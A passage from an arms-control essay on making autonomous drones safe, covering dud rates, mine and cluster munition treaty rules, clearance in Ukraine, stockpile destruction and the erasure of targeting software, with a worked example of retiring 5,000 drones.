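A limit on area works only if the drone's navigation is accurate. Suppose an enemy jams satellite navigation and the drone's estimate of its position drifts by 2% of the distance flown. After 20 minutes at 100 kilometres an hour, the estimate could be wrong by about 670 metres. After nine hours, as long as the newer Harpy can circle, the error could reach 18 kilometres, and the drone might be over a different town while its software still placed it inside the search area. The drone can correct the drift by comparing the ground with stored pictures, unless cloud or snow hides the ground.

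Flying home keeps the warhead off other people's land but halves the drone's range. A drone that can fly 40 kilometres has to turn round after 20, and an army that buys cheap one-way drones is unlikely to accept that. The enemy might also follow the drone to its launch site, and soldiers there would have to approach a weapon that may have been damaged in flight.

### Self-destruction and self-deactivation

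The CCW's rules on landmines and booby-traps, *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), distinguish destroying a munition from disabling it. A *self-destruction* mechanism automatically destroys the munition. *Self-deactivation* makes it inoperable because an essential part, such as a battery, irreversibly runs out.

Self-destruction removes the explosive by detonating it. If a drone's timer runs out above a busy street, the blast and debris can kill people just as an attack would. The drone should therefore fly to empty ground first, which requires working navigation and enough power. Self-destruction may also destroy the drone's records, which some armies would consider an advantage.

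Self-deactivation is quieter than self-destruction and in one way more dependable, since a battery runs down without any mechanism having to work, but the explosive remains. Handicap International's *Landmine use in Ukraine* (2026) warns that the explosives in munitions do not expire, and that munitions from the Second World War still cause incidents in Ukraine. Someone who finds a deactivated munition usually can't tell it from a live one. It might not be safe to touch, which is why the protocol bans self-deactivating mines if their anti-handling device, a trigger that reacts to tampering, can still work after the mine has deactivated.

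### The rules of 1907

Governments faced a similar problem at sea more than a century ago. Contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, could drift into shipping lanes and sink neutral vessels. The 1907 Hague Convention VIII therefore prohibited weapons that stayed dangerous in three situations:

- An unanchored mine had to become harmless within an hour of the person who laid it losing control of it.
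- An anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose.
- A torpedo had to become harmless once it had missed.

After the war, each country had to do all it could to remove its own mines, and to tell its former enemy where it had anchored mines off the enemy's coast.

These rules don't cover drones, but the principle behind them still applies. A weapon should become harmless when its user loses control of it or the attack no longer has a purpose. A drone without a radio link is arguably out of its user's control from the moment of launch. If the one-hour limit applied to it, the army could still search an empty plateau for radars for 20 minutes, but it could not hunt vehicles near a town for 12 hours or let a Harpy circle for nine hours.

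The convention also had large loopholes. Countries that did not yet own suitable mines promised only to convert their existing ones "as soon as possible", and the rules applied only if every country in the war had joined. A legal study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since. It has still influenced customary law, which binds states because they have long followed its rules as law. The study also considers the convention not strictly relevant to modern influence mines, which detect a ship without touching it. A treaty that described today's drones too exactly could become outdated in the same way.

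### How many scattered mines may remain

The amended mines protocol requires anti-personnel mines that armies drop from aircraft or fire from artillery to be designed and built so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. Mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same standard unless they are in a marked, guarded and fenced area.

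For 10,000 activated mines, the limits are:

- after 30 days: 10,000 × 0.10 = 1,000 mines that have not self-destructed
- after 120 days: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 mines that still function

If 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up therefore has to disable at least 990 of them, or 99%. A farmer who steps on one of the 1,000 after four months has a 1% chance of setting it off. But a clearance team can't tell which ten still work, so it has to treat all 1,000 as live.

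Even more mines may remain, because the limits apply only to activated ones. If 500 of the 10,000 never arm themselves, the 10% limit applies to the other 9,500, and as many as 1,450 could be left on the ground. The protocol sets no percentages for scattered anti-vehicle mines. It requires them to have a self-destruct or similar mechanism, with a back-up, only "to the extent feasible".

### Claimed and observed failure rates

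Governments that wanted to keep cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over an area, have made similar promises about reliability. Their best example was the M85, a bomblet with a self-destruction mechanism and a claimed failure rate below 1%. Israel used it in southern Lebanon in 2006. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) examined the places it had hit and estimated that about 10% of the bomblets had failed. At the three sites with the best data, the rates were 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%.

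Other Israeli bomblets failed more often. Clearance experts cited in Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon* estimated that many of them had an average failure rate of about 25%.

| Failure rate | Duds among 10,000 bomblets |
|---|---|
| Claimed for the M85: under 1% | fewer than 100 |
| Observed for the M85 in Lebanon: about 10% | about 1,000 |
| Estimated for many Israeli bomblets in Lebanon: about 25% | about 2,500 |

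The self-destruction mechanism was meant to detonate M85 bomblets whose impact fuze had failed, but both depended on the same arming process. When bomblets collided or were damaged on leaving the shell, arming could stop halfway, and then neither mechanism worked. If the impact fuze and the self-destruction mechanism each fail 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, 1% of bomblets become duds. But if damage disables both mechanisms in 9% of bomblets, the dud rate rises to 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.01, or about 9.9%. Improving the self-destruction mechanism would then barely reduce the number of duds.

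Tests had missed much of this. King and colleagues explain that testers usually fired the bomblets at hard ground, where the impact fuze tends to work, so they hardly tested the self-destruction mechanism.

Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study, clears mines and campaigns against cluster munitions, but one of the three authors was chief scientist at Norway's defence research institute. The study also took a cautious approach by leaving out cases in which a whole container had failed to open properly. The M85 failed much less often than American bomblets without self-destruction, although its newer design or better manufacture may explain part of the difference. The results show that a promising test result can be wrong by a factor of ten, but they can't show how well scattered mines meet the protocol's limits, since a mine doesn't have to explode on landing.

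Lithuania has since left the 2008 convention that bans cluster munitions, citing better safety and self-destruction mechanisms. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) replies that no newer design changes the main findings, and that complex self-destruction mechanisms can make clearance more dangerous. It adds that even a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon.

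Some manufacturers counted only "hazardous" duds, which excluded bomblets that had never armed. To imitate rough handling, Norwegian researchers put unarmed duds into concrete mixers. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *Dangerous dud rate*, about 24% of the duds exploded, destroying 32 mixers. The rate for M85s was 19.4%.

### What carries over to drones

A drone is bigger than a bomblet and usually carries one warhead, not the hundreds in a cluster munition, but drones launched in large numbers can still leave many duds. Norwegian People's Aid gives the example of 500 missiles that fail 10% of the time. They leave 50 duds if each carries a single warhead and 47,500 if each carries 950 bomblets. At the same failure rate, an army that launches 100,000 drones a month would leave 10,000 duds a month.

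A single fault in a drone can also disable several safeguards at once. A dead battery, for example, may cut power to the navigation, the radio that would receive an abort signal and the self-destruction mechanism. The warhead could still explode, because its fuze may have its own power supply or not need one.

Unlike a mine, a drone could use its software and sensors to cross-check its position, head for empty ground when its time runs out and, if it has a communications link, report where it came down. None of this works if the computer freezes. A better design would keep the warhead armed only while the rest of the drone was working, so that a frozen computer or a flat battery would disarm it. Even then, a crash could jam the fuze in the armed position.

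The mines protocol defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground that explodes when a person or vehicle comes close or touches it, so it does not cover most drones. A drone that lands beside a road and waits for a lorry arguably fits that definition, at least while it is waiting.

The 2008 cluster munitions convention sets a more useful precedent. Mine Action Review's *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026* (2026) explains that the convention exempts weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to find and attack a single target, and has both electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which Ukraine has reportedly used against two Russian tanks, seems to qualify. Its submunitions are arguably autonomous weapons, because no person chooses which tank they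 attack. Members of the convention have therefore agreed that some weapons that find their own targets need two ways of becoming harmless, and there seems to be no good reason to require fewer for an armed drone.

### Who has to record, mark and clear

A drone that crashes with its warhead intact is normally *unexploded ordnance*, meaning someone used it and it failed to explode. Unused drones that an army leaves behind in a retreat are *abandoned ordnance*. The CCW's Protocol V, the Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War, covers both, but not mines, which have their own protocol.

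Whoever controls the territory must mark and clear it as soon as feasible after active hostilities end, starting with the places that pose a serious risk to people. The party in control is often the country that was attacked. Ukraine, for example, has to deal with the Russian drones that failed to explode in Zaporizhzhia. An army that used the weapons but does not control the land must help "where feasible" with money, equipment, experts or information. Parties must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians, such as warnings and fences.

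Armies must record, as far as practicable, where they used or abandoned munitions so that these can be cleared. After the fighting, they must hand over this information, subject to their security interests. A voluntary annex suggests recording the areas attacked, the types and approximate numbers of munitions, and the likely location of duds, and telling clearance teams how to dispose of the munitions safely.

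Autonomous drones make such records harder to keep. An artillery crew knows roughly where its shells landed, but an army that launches a drone without a radio may know only the area it was meant to search. The army could at least count the drones that it can't confirm exploded. If it sends 200 drones into a valley and confirms 150 explosions, it should report that up to 50 warheads may be lying there, or outside the valley if navigation failed. It could also record each drone's time limit and how its fuze becomes safe, although it is unlikely to share the fuze design with an enemy during a war.

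Governments can promise more than the protocol requires. When the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023, Ukraine's defence minister promised that the country would record where its forces used the weapons and clear those areas after recapturing them.

### Unexploded drones in Ukraine

Clearance teams in Ukraine have to work while the fighting continues. The United Nations Mine Action Service's page *Ukraine* describes unexploded drone munitions in civilian areas as "unstable" and "movement-sensitive". Drones often come down or get tangled with their explosives intact, and police and emergency-service teams have had to develop new ways to remove them and make them safe. Some clearances are quick. In UN News' *Civilian dangers multiply as drones transform Ukraine’s battlefield* (2026), Paul Heslop, a UN adviser on mine clearance, recalls a drone that hit an apartment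 block at night without exploding. Responders evacuated the building and defused the drone, and the residents were home within two hours.

Clearance teams used to move a suspicious device from a distance, and if nothing happened they could be fairly confident that it was safe to handle. Modern fuzes have made this precaution unreliable. Hewitson and Timtchenko (2026) warn in *Ukraine Rethinks Mine Clearance for a New Age* that a device may now react to a person's approach, to magnetism or to disturbance, or explode after a programmed delay. To find out whether it is safe, someone may have to take it partly apart, which can set it off. With an autonomous drone, the team would also need to know whether the computer was still running and could still detonate the warhead.

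Working drones make it harder to clear failed ones. Since 2023 Ukraine has barred non-governmental teams from working within 20 kilometres of the front. Mine Action Review reports that officials now advise them to stay 30 kilometres away because of the danger from small piloted drones. Along a front of about 1,200 kilometres, the extra ten kilometres adds roughly 12,000 square kilometres to the area these teams are told to avoid. Nets that protect roads from drones also make it harder to remove munitions. According to unconfirmed reports, Russia has coated some drones with toxic substances, which would endanger anyone who touched the wreckage.

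National figures show the scale of the work, though they combine drones with mines, shells and other explosive items. In February 2026, about 132,000 square kilometres of Ukraine were potentially contaminated, according to Handicap International. By November, one military service had surveyed and cleared more than 2,300 square kilometres and neutralised over 260,000 explosive items (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Three times Kyiv’s area*, 2026). By September, Ukraine had counted 1,688 civilians harmed by mines and unexploded munitions, and farmers were the worst-hit occupation (Katola, *Mines and unexploded munitions have harmed 1,688 civilians since Russia’s full-scale invasion*, 2026).

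Teams have to check land suspected of contamination, though much of it turns out to be safe. Government data show that in 2025 they cleared 41.4 square kilometres of land suspected or confirmed to be contaminated with cluster munitions. About 93% of that area contained none. Better records of where munitions fell could have spared the teams some of that work, and a drone that reported its last position before it crashed could narrow a search from a valley to one field.

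## Withdrawing weapons, destroying stocks and retiring their software

A drone in a depot is easier to make safe than one lying in a field, because the army knows where it is and nobody has tried to detonate it. Getting rid of a whole stock can still take decades. Greece should have destroyed its anti-personnel mines by March 2008 and now expects to finish in March 2027.

Most weapons leave service because they are old or something better has replaced them. When a new law or a serious defect forces an army to retire a weapon, commanders may be tempted to use up the stock first. If the defect is that a drone hits too many civilians, launching the remaining drones would risk more of the harm that the withdrawal is meant to prevent.

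### From the decision to the certificate

The order to retire a weapon should set a date after which no unit may launch it and name an official who is responsible for the stock until none is left.

Staff then count the weapons by serial number, including those at training schools or at the factory for repair. Records can be badly wrong. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document 1.0* (2026) reports that in 2021 Britain discovered cluster munitions it had not known it still had and destroyed them by September.

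Until the weapons are destroyed, storekeepers have to prevent theft and fire. Damaged lithium batteries can catch fire by themselves, so they belong in a different building from the warheads. In wartime, the enemy may capture the store. Russian quadcopters have dropped small anti-personnel mines called PFMs in Ukraine, which had not finished destroying its own stock. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on stockpile destruction and mines retained to the mine ban treaty* (2025) notes that nobody can tell whether these mines came from Russian stores or captured Ukrainian ones.

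Next, technicians remove the fuze, the warhead and the battery. This can be the most dangerous step. In March 2008, an explosion killed 26 people at a site in Gërdec, Albania, where workers were dismantling old ammunition. Designers can reduce the danger by making warheads that unscrew, which are safer to remove than ones that are glued in. But the makers of cheap one-way drones have little reason to think about taking them apart.

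Workers then shred or crush the airframe and destroy the parts that make it a weapon, such as the arming circuit. They also have to deal with the waste, because ash from burned munitions can contain lead and cutting carbon fibre produces harmful dust.

Finally, a certificate records each serial number, the date, the method and a witness. Outside inspectors can check a stock without opening every crate. Suppose an army has 5,000 warheads, one to a crate, and has swapped 50 of them for dummies to keep the real ones. If inspectors open 300 crates at random, each dummy has a 94% chance of being missed, so the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or 95%. But inspectors can sample only what the army has declared, so they would not detect 50 warheads left off the list.

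### Open pits and closed chambers

The cheapest way to destroy explosives is usually to burn them or blow them up in an open pit. Workers hardly handle the munitions, which is an advantage if the munitions have become too unstable to cut open. But the smoke drifts over people who live downwind, and metals and unburned explosive can get into the soil and groundwater.

A closed detonation chamber or armoured furnace contains the blast, and filters clean the gases before they escape. It pollutes much less, but it is expensive to build and can destroy only a small amount at a time. Workers may also have to cut large munitions into pieces to fit them in, which adds to the danger.

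The US National Academies concluded in *Alternatives for the Demilitarization of Conventional Munitions* (2019) that alternatives existed for almost everything the Army's depots were burning or detonating in the open. American rules have restricted the open burning of hazardous waste since 1980, with an exception for explosives that can't safely be disposed of any other way. As closed methods improve, fewer munitions should qualify for that exception.

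Objections from nearby residents can change how a stockpile is destroyed. In 2012 an explosion at Camp Minden in Louisiana led investigators to roughly 7,000 tonnes of artillery propellant that a disposal contractor, Explo Systems, had stored improperly. The authorities planned to burn it in the open, but after residents protested they used a closed furnace with filters, finishing in 2017. The furnace took longer, and propellant becomes less stable with age, but the residents seem to have been right to accept a small continuing risk of explosion to avoid smoke they were certain to breathe.

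Drone warheads are small and, if an army retires them promptly, not very old, so they are good candidates for destruction in a closed chamber, with open detonation kept for the few that are unsafe to move. Members of the cluster munitions convention are also paying more attention to pollution. Peru planned the demolition of its last cluster munitions in 2023 to limit the ecological damage, and CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) reports that the convention's latest five-year plan covers the environment in more depth than any earlier plan.

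### Three treaties and their deadlines

Three treaties that ban whole classes of weapon have also required their members to destroy existing stocks.

| | Chemical weapons | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2007, with extensions to 2012 | Four years after the treaty binds a state | Eight years after the treaty binds a state |
| Destroyed by members | 72,304 tonnes | More than 55 million | 1.49 million, containing 179 million submunitions |
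| Declared stocks left | None | About 3.6 million in late 2025 | None |
| Main check | International inspectors | Members' own reports | Members' own reports |

Chemical weapons had the strictest checks. Inspectors from the OPCW, the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, verified the destruction of every declared tonne and kept monitoring the last two American plants as they closed. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023, more than eleven years after the treaty's original final deadline. Nayan (2023), in *The Chemical Disarmament and the United States*, notes that the country met a revised deadline only after several extensions.

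These figures cover only what governments declared. A UN official told the Security Council in March 2026 that more than a hundred further sites in Syria may have been involved in the former government's chemical weapons work (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention. Armies also abandoned old weapons abroad, and the OPCW's Executive Council was still considering progress on destroying them in March (OPCW, 2026).

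The mine treaty had a much shorter deadline, and most members met their obligations. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines counts 94 states that have finished destroying their stockpiles. Greece and Ukraine have not finished. The Hellenic Republic's *Statement on Stockpile Destruction* (2025) reports that Greece had 179,834 mines left in December 2025 and that a company in Croatia was destroying them. Greece had destroyed 81,513 in roughly the previous five and a half months, or about 15,000 a month. At that rate the rest would take a year, so its target of March 2027 looks realistic, though that is 19 years after its deadline.

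Ukraine's deadline under the Mine Ban Treaty for destroying its stockpiled antipersonnel mines passed in June 2010, and in 2025 it still had more than 3.3 million. It has since told the United Nations that it is suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, and in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* the Arms Control Association expected Finland and Poland to follow in early 2026. By November all five had left. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined, and the treaty had 162 members, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

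Checks on compliance are weak too. In 2025 only 79 of the 163 members that owed an annual report had submitted one, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties, Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025). Many of the others may have had nothing to declare, but when a treaty relies on members' own reports, it's hard to distinguish a state with no mines from one that is hiding them.

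Members of the chemical weapons treaty have destroyed all the stocks they declared, and so have members of the cluster munitions convention. The convention's review lists 41 members that did so, while DanChurchAid, citing the campaigners' annual monitor, gives 42. Bulgaria and Peru needed extensions. Some states got help from others; Italy, for example, finished destroying munitions from Bulgaria in April 2024. But in March 2025 Lithuania left the convention, becoming the first state to leave a humanitarian treaty that bans a whole class of weapons. Another 17 states outside the convention still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to.

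Destroying their stocks slowed governments that later changed their minds, but did not stop them. A country that leaves the treaty after destroying a million mines has to build or buy new ones, which takes money and time and is hard to do in secret. The delay could be very short for autonomous drones.

### What is left after the airframes

A factory network that makes 100,000 drones a month can replace 5,000 airframes in a day and a half. The expensive part of an autonomous drone is the work that went into its software, and shredding the drone does not destroy that work.

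The trained model that recognises targets might also be on the laptops that technicians use to load it, the update servers, the backups, the developers' computers and an ally's test range. If there are 60 such copies and the army has an independent 99% chance of finding and erasing each one, it has only a 55% chance of erasing them all (0.99⁶⁰). A single surviving copy could be installed on any number of new drones.

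Encryption can help if the army plans for it from the start. If every copy of the software is encrypted and the key exists in only a few places, destroying the key makes all the copies useless. This fails if anybody ever saved an unencrypted copy, and captured drones may contain one, as the computers from Zaporizhzhia did.

A drone may accept only new software that has been digitally signed with the army's private key. If technicians shut down the update server or destroy the key too soon, they can no longer send the drones an update that disables targeting. They should send that update first, confirm that each drone has installed it, and only then withdraw the key so that nobody can use it to restore the old software.

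Training data needs separate treatment, because anyone with the labelled images can train a similar model. The target library, which lists the profiles the drone may attack, is smaller and even easier to hide. Erasing both would slow down the original developers, but they would still know how to build the system and could train a new model on the many photographs of military lorries on the internet.

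Many of the weapons' parts are ordinary commercial goods. Motors, cameras and small computers can be reused in drones that inspect power lines, so destroying them would be wasteful. But deleting a file from a storage chip often leaves its contents recoverable, so technicians should wipe the chips thoroughly or destroy them.

Recognition software can also have peaceful uses. A model that spots rocket launchers might help monitors check a ceasefire. It becomes part of an autonomous weapon when engineers connect it to something that can attack without a person's approval, so a ban has to forbid that connection as well as the existing drones. Nobody can prove that every copy of a piece of software has been deleted, whereas inspectors could watch nerve agent being neutralised.

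Destroying the airframes is still worthwhile because it removes drones that a commander could launch immediately, along with explosives that would otherwise deteriorate in a depot.

### Records to keep and data to erase

Investigators may need the software and mission logs that a cautious army would most like to erase. If a drone hit a bus in heavy rain three years ago, the best way to find out why is to run the same version of the software on similar images. The passengers' families may also need the mission log to prove which army launched the drone.

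| Material | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Serial numbers and destruction certificates | Keep, so that others can check the count |
| Mission logs, with the software version and attack threshold | Keep for as long as anyone could bring a claim |
| Trial results, known defects and the legal review | Keep, since a later weapon may have the same fault |
| Trained model and target library | Erase, apart from one sealed copy if strikes remain under investigation |
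| Keys for approving updates | Destroy after the last disabling update |
| Images of identifiable people | Erase unless they are evidence |

The sealed copy preserves the capability that the army is supposed to be giving up. One solution is to encrypt it and divide the key among five holders, such as a court, a parliamentary committee, an auditor, the ministry and an international body, so that any three together can open it. The ministry could not open it alone, and the loss of one or two parts would not destroy the evidence. The holders should also agree on a date for erasing it. This arrangement depends on the ministry not having kept another copy, and the other four holders can't check whether it has.

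An army might use a treaty's duty to destroy weapons as an excuse to erase evidence of unlawful strikes. Therefore, nobody should erase a weapon's logs or models until someone outside the unit that used it has confirmed that no investigation needs them.

### Military policies and the Geneva drafts

American demilitarisation rules were written mainly for equipment. Under the Pentagon's demilitarisation manual, officials give each item a code. One code requires them to destroy an item so completely that nobody can repair it, another requires this only for its key parts, and ammunition and explosives have a separate code. This works well for a gun barrel, but a drone's code does not obviously cover an AI model on the developer's server, so the purchase contract has to cover the model.

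Directive 3000.09 mainly covers the development, approval and use of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. This ability is useful in an emergency, but someone can turn a deactivated system back on.

Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a Ministry of Defence directive, covers safety and responsibility throughout an AI system's life. The ministry's standard procurement cycle ends with disposal. A whole-life approach is the right starting point, but a project manager also needs to know who must erase which copies of the software and who confirms the erasure.

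The Geneva talks have paid little attention to disposal. In March 2026 more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control throughout a weapon's lifecycle, which the Lieber Institute describes as running from design and development to deployment and use. The eleven principles of 2019 similarly call for risk assessments during design, development, testing and deployment. They also say that states should consider the risk of terrorists acquiring the weapons, which could happen at a neglected depot. Negotiators could cover disposal without first agreeing on human control, because even governments that want to keep autonomous drones have reason to prevent their theft.

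### The people who live near the depot

An army stores and tests weapons for the benefit of a whole country, but this endangers the people who live nearby. Those who benefit should pay to remove the danger, usually through the state. The state can hire a company to do the work, but it remains responsible for making sure the work is done. At Camp Minden, for example, the contractor Explo Systems went bankrupt and left the propellant for others to deal with.

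Residents who knew about the depot when they moved in and paid less for their houses have less reason to complain about ordinary noise and traffic, but not about dangers that the authorities or their contractors concealed. Children had no choice about where to live, so this reasoning doesn't apply to them.

Residents should at least learn what the army is destroying, how and when, early enough to object. In November 2026, ABC News reported that the US Army had postponed a plan to detonate nearly 10,000 pounds of lead azide, a very sensitive explosive, at a plant in Iowa. People living near the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky campaigned for years against incinerating its nerve agent, and the Army neutralised it chemically instead. Their objections contributed to the delay in destroying the agent, so a missed deadline doesn't always indicate bad faith.

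Sending weapons abroad for destruction moves the risk to other people. Greece's mines, for example, now endanger workers in Croatia instead of soldiers in Greece. That can be fair if the foreign plant is safer and the people living nearby know what it handles, but not if a government chooses the plant because the local rules are lax.

### Selling weapons or keeping them in reserve

Selling old weapons abroad empties a government's own stocks but leaves the weapons in use. The treaties on mines and cluster munitions therefore let member states transfer them for destruction, or in small numbers for training, but not for use.

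States outside the treaties are not bound by them. The United States announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, seemingly reversing a 1992 moratorium on exports, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to deliver nearly 50,000 American cluster munitions, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026).

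Helping a country under attack can be a good reason to supply weapons, but that reason has to justify the supply on its own. The seller also saves the cost of destroying the weapons, which gives it a motive to overlook their faults. If an army retires a drone because it mistakes buses for troop carriers, selling the drone exposes civilians in another country to the same fault. The buyer also gets the software, and the seller can't recover the copies if the buyer later misuses them.

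Keeping a few banned weapons can be reasonable, since clearance teams need something to practise on. Both treaties allow members to keep the minimum number absolutely necessary for training and for developing ways to detect and destroy them. Some governments interpret this limit loosely. In 2025, 58 members of the mine treaty reported keeping mines. Bangladesh was keeping 12,050 and reported using none of them for permitted purposes in 2024. France reported acquiring and using a single submunition to develop a way of neutralising cluster munitions. Belgium decided it no longer needed any for training and neutralised its whole collection.

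A larger reserve for use in war is harder to justify, because a promise not to use a weapon is much less credible if a government could break it within hours, when fear and anger are greatest. Rivals would expect this and keep reserves of their own. Supporters of a reserve could point to Finland and the Baltic states, which destroyed their mines and now want them again. But a country that no longer thinks it can defend itself under a treaty should leave it openly. The mine treaty requires six months' notice, and a state at war when the notice expires remains bound until the war ends.

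### A stock of 5,000 drones

Suppose a country joins a treaty that requires an operator to approve every strike on a vehicle. The country has four years to comply, and its army owns 5,000 drones that choose their own targets and have no radio.

The army forbids any further launches and counts its drones. It finds 4,962 in its depots and 30 at the manufacturer for repair, but cannot find the other eight. Each drone holds two kilograms of explosive, so the stock contains about ten tonnes, more than twice the weight of the lead azide in Iowa. A closed chamber that can destroy 100 warheads a day could clear the stock in 50 working days.

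The army could instead convert the drones to operator control by adding a camera link and a radio or fibre-optic cable. Suppose conversion costs $1,500 per drone, plus $4 million for design and testing, while destroying a drone costs $400 and a new operator-controlled one costs $3,000. For each drone that the army still needs, conversion saves $3,000 + $400 − $1,500 = $1,900, so it recovers the $4 million if the army needs more than about 2,100 drones. If the army needs only 1,000, destroying the whole stock and buying new ones is cheaper.

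Cost alone should not decide whether to convert or destroy the drones, because conversion solves only some problems. If the drones failed the rule only because nobody could approve their strikes, a reliable link and a well-trained operator would be enough, though an operator with ten seconds and a blurred picture would be little help. If the fuzes are also unreliable, the army should destroy the drones, because an operator would not reduce the number of live warheads left in fields.

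A rival will want to know how easily the army could reverse the conversion. If the approval step is only a line of software, the army could remove it in an evening. A better conversion removes the computer that recognises targets and fits an arming circuit that needs a signal from the operator. If undoing this takes a technician two hours per drone, 5,000 drones would take 10,000 hours, or five working weeks for 50 technicians. A country with a large drone industry could buy 5,000 new drones at least as quickly, so destroying the old ones would give its rivals hardly any more warning than converting them properly.

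The army should probably convert the drones that it needs and that have sound fuzes, and destroy the rest. Inspectors could open a random sample of the converted drones, as they would with crates of warheads, and check the arming circuit and software version. The final certificate should list 4,992 drones as destroyed or converted and eight as missing. The eight missing drones are a minor military threat, but each contains a complete copy of the targeting software.
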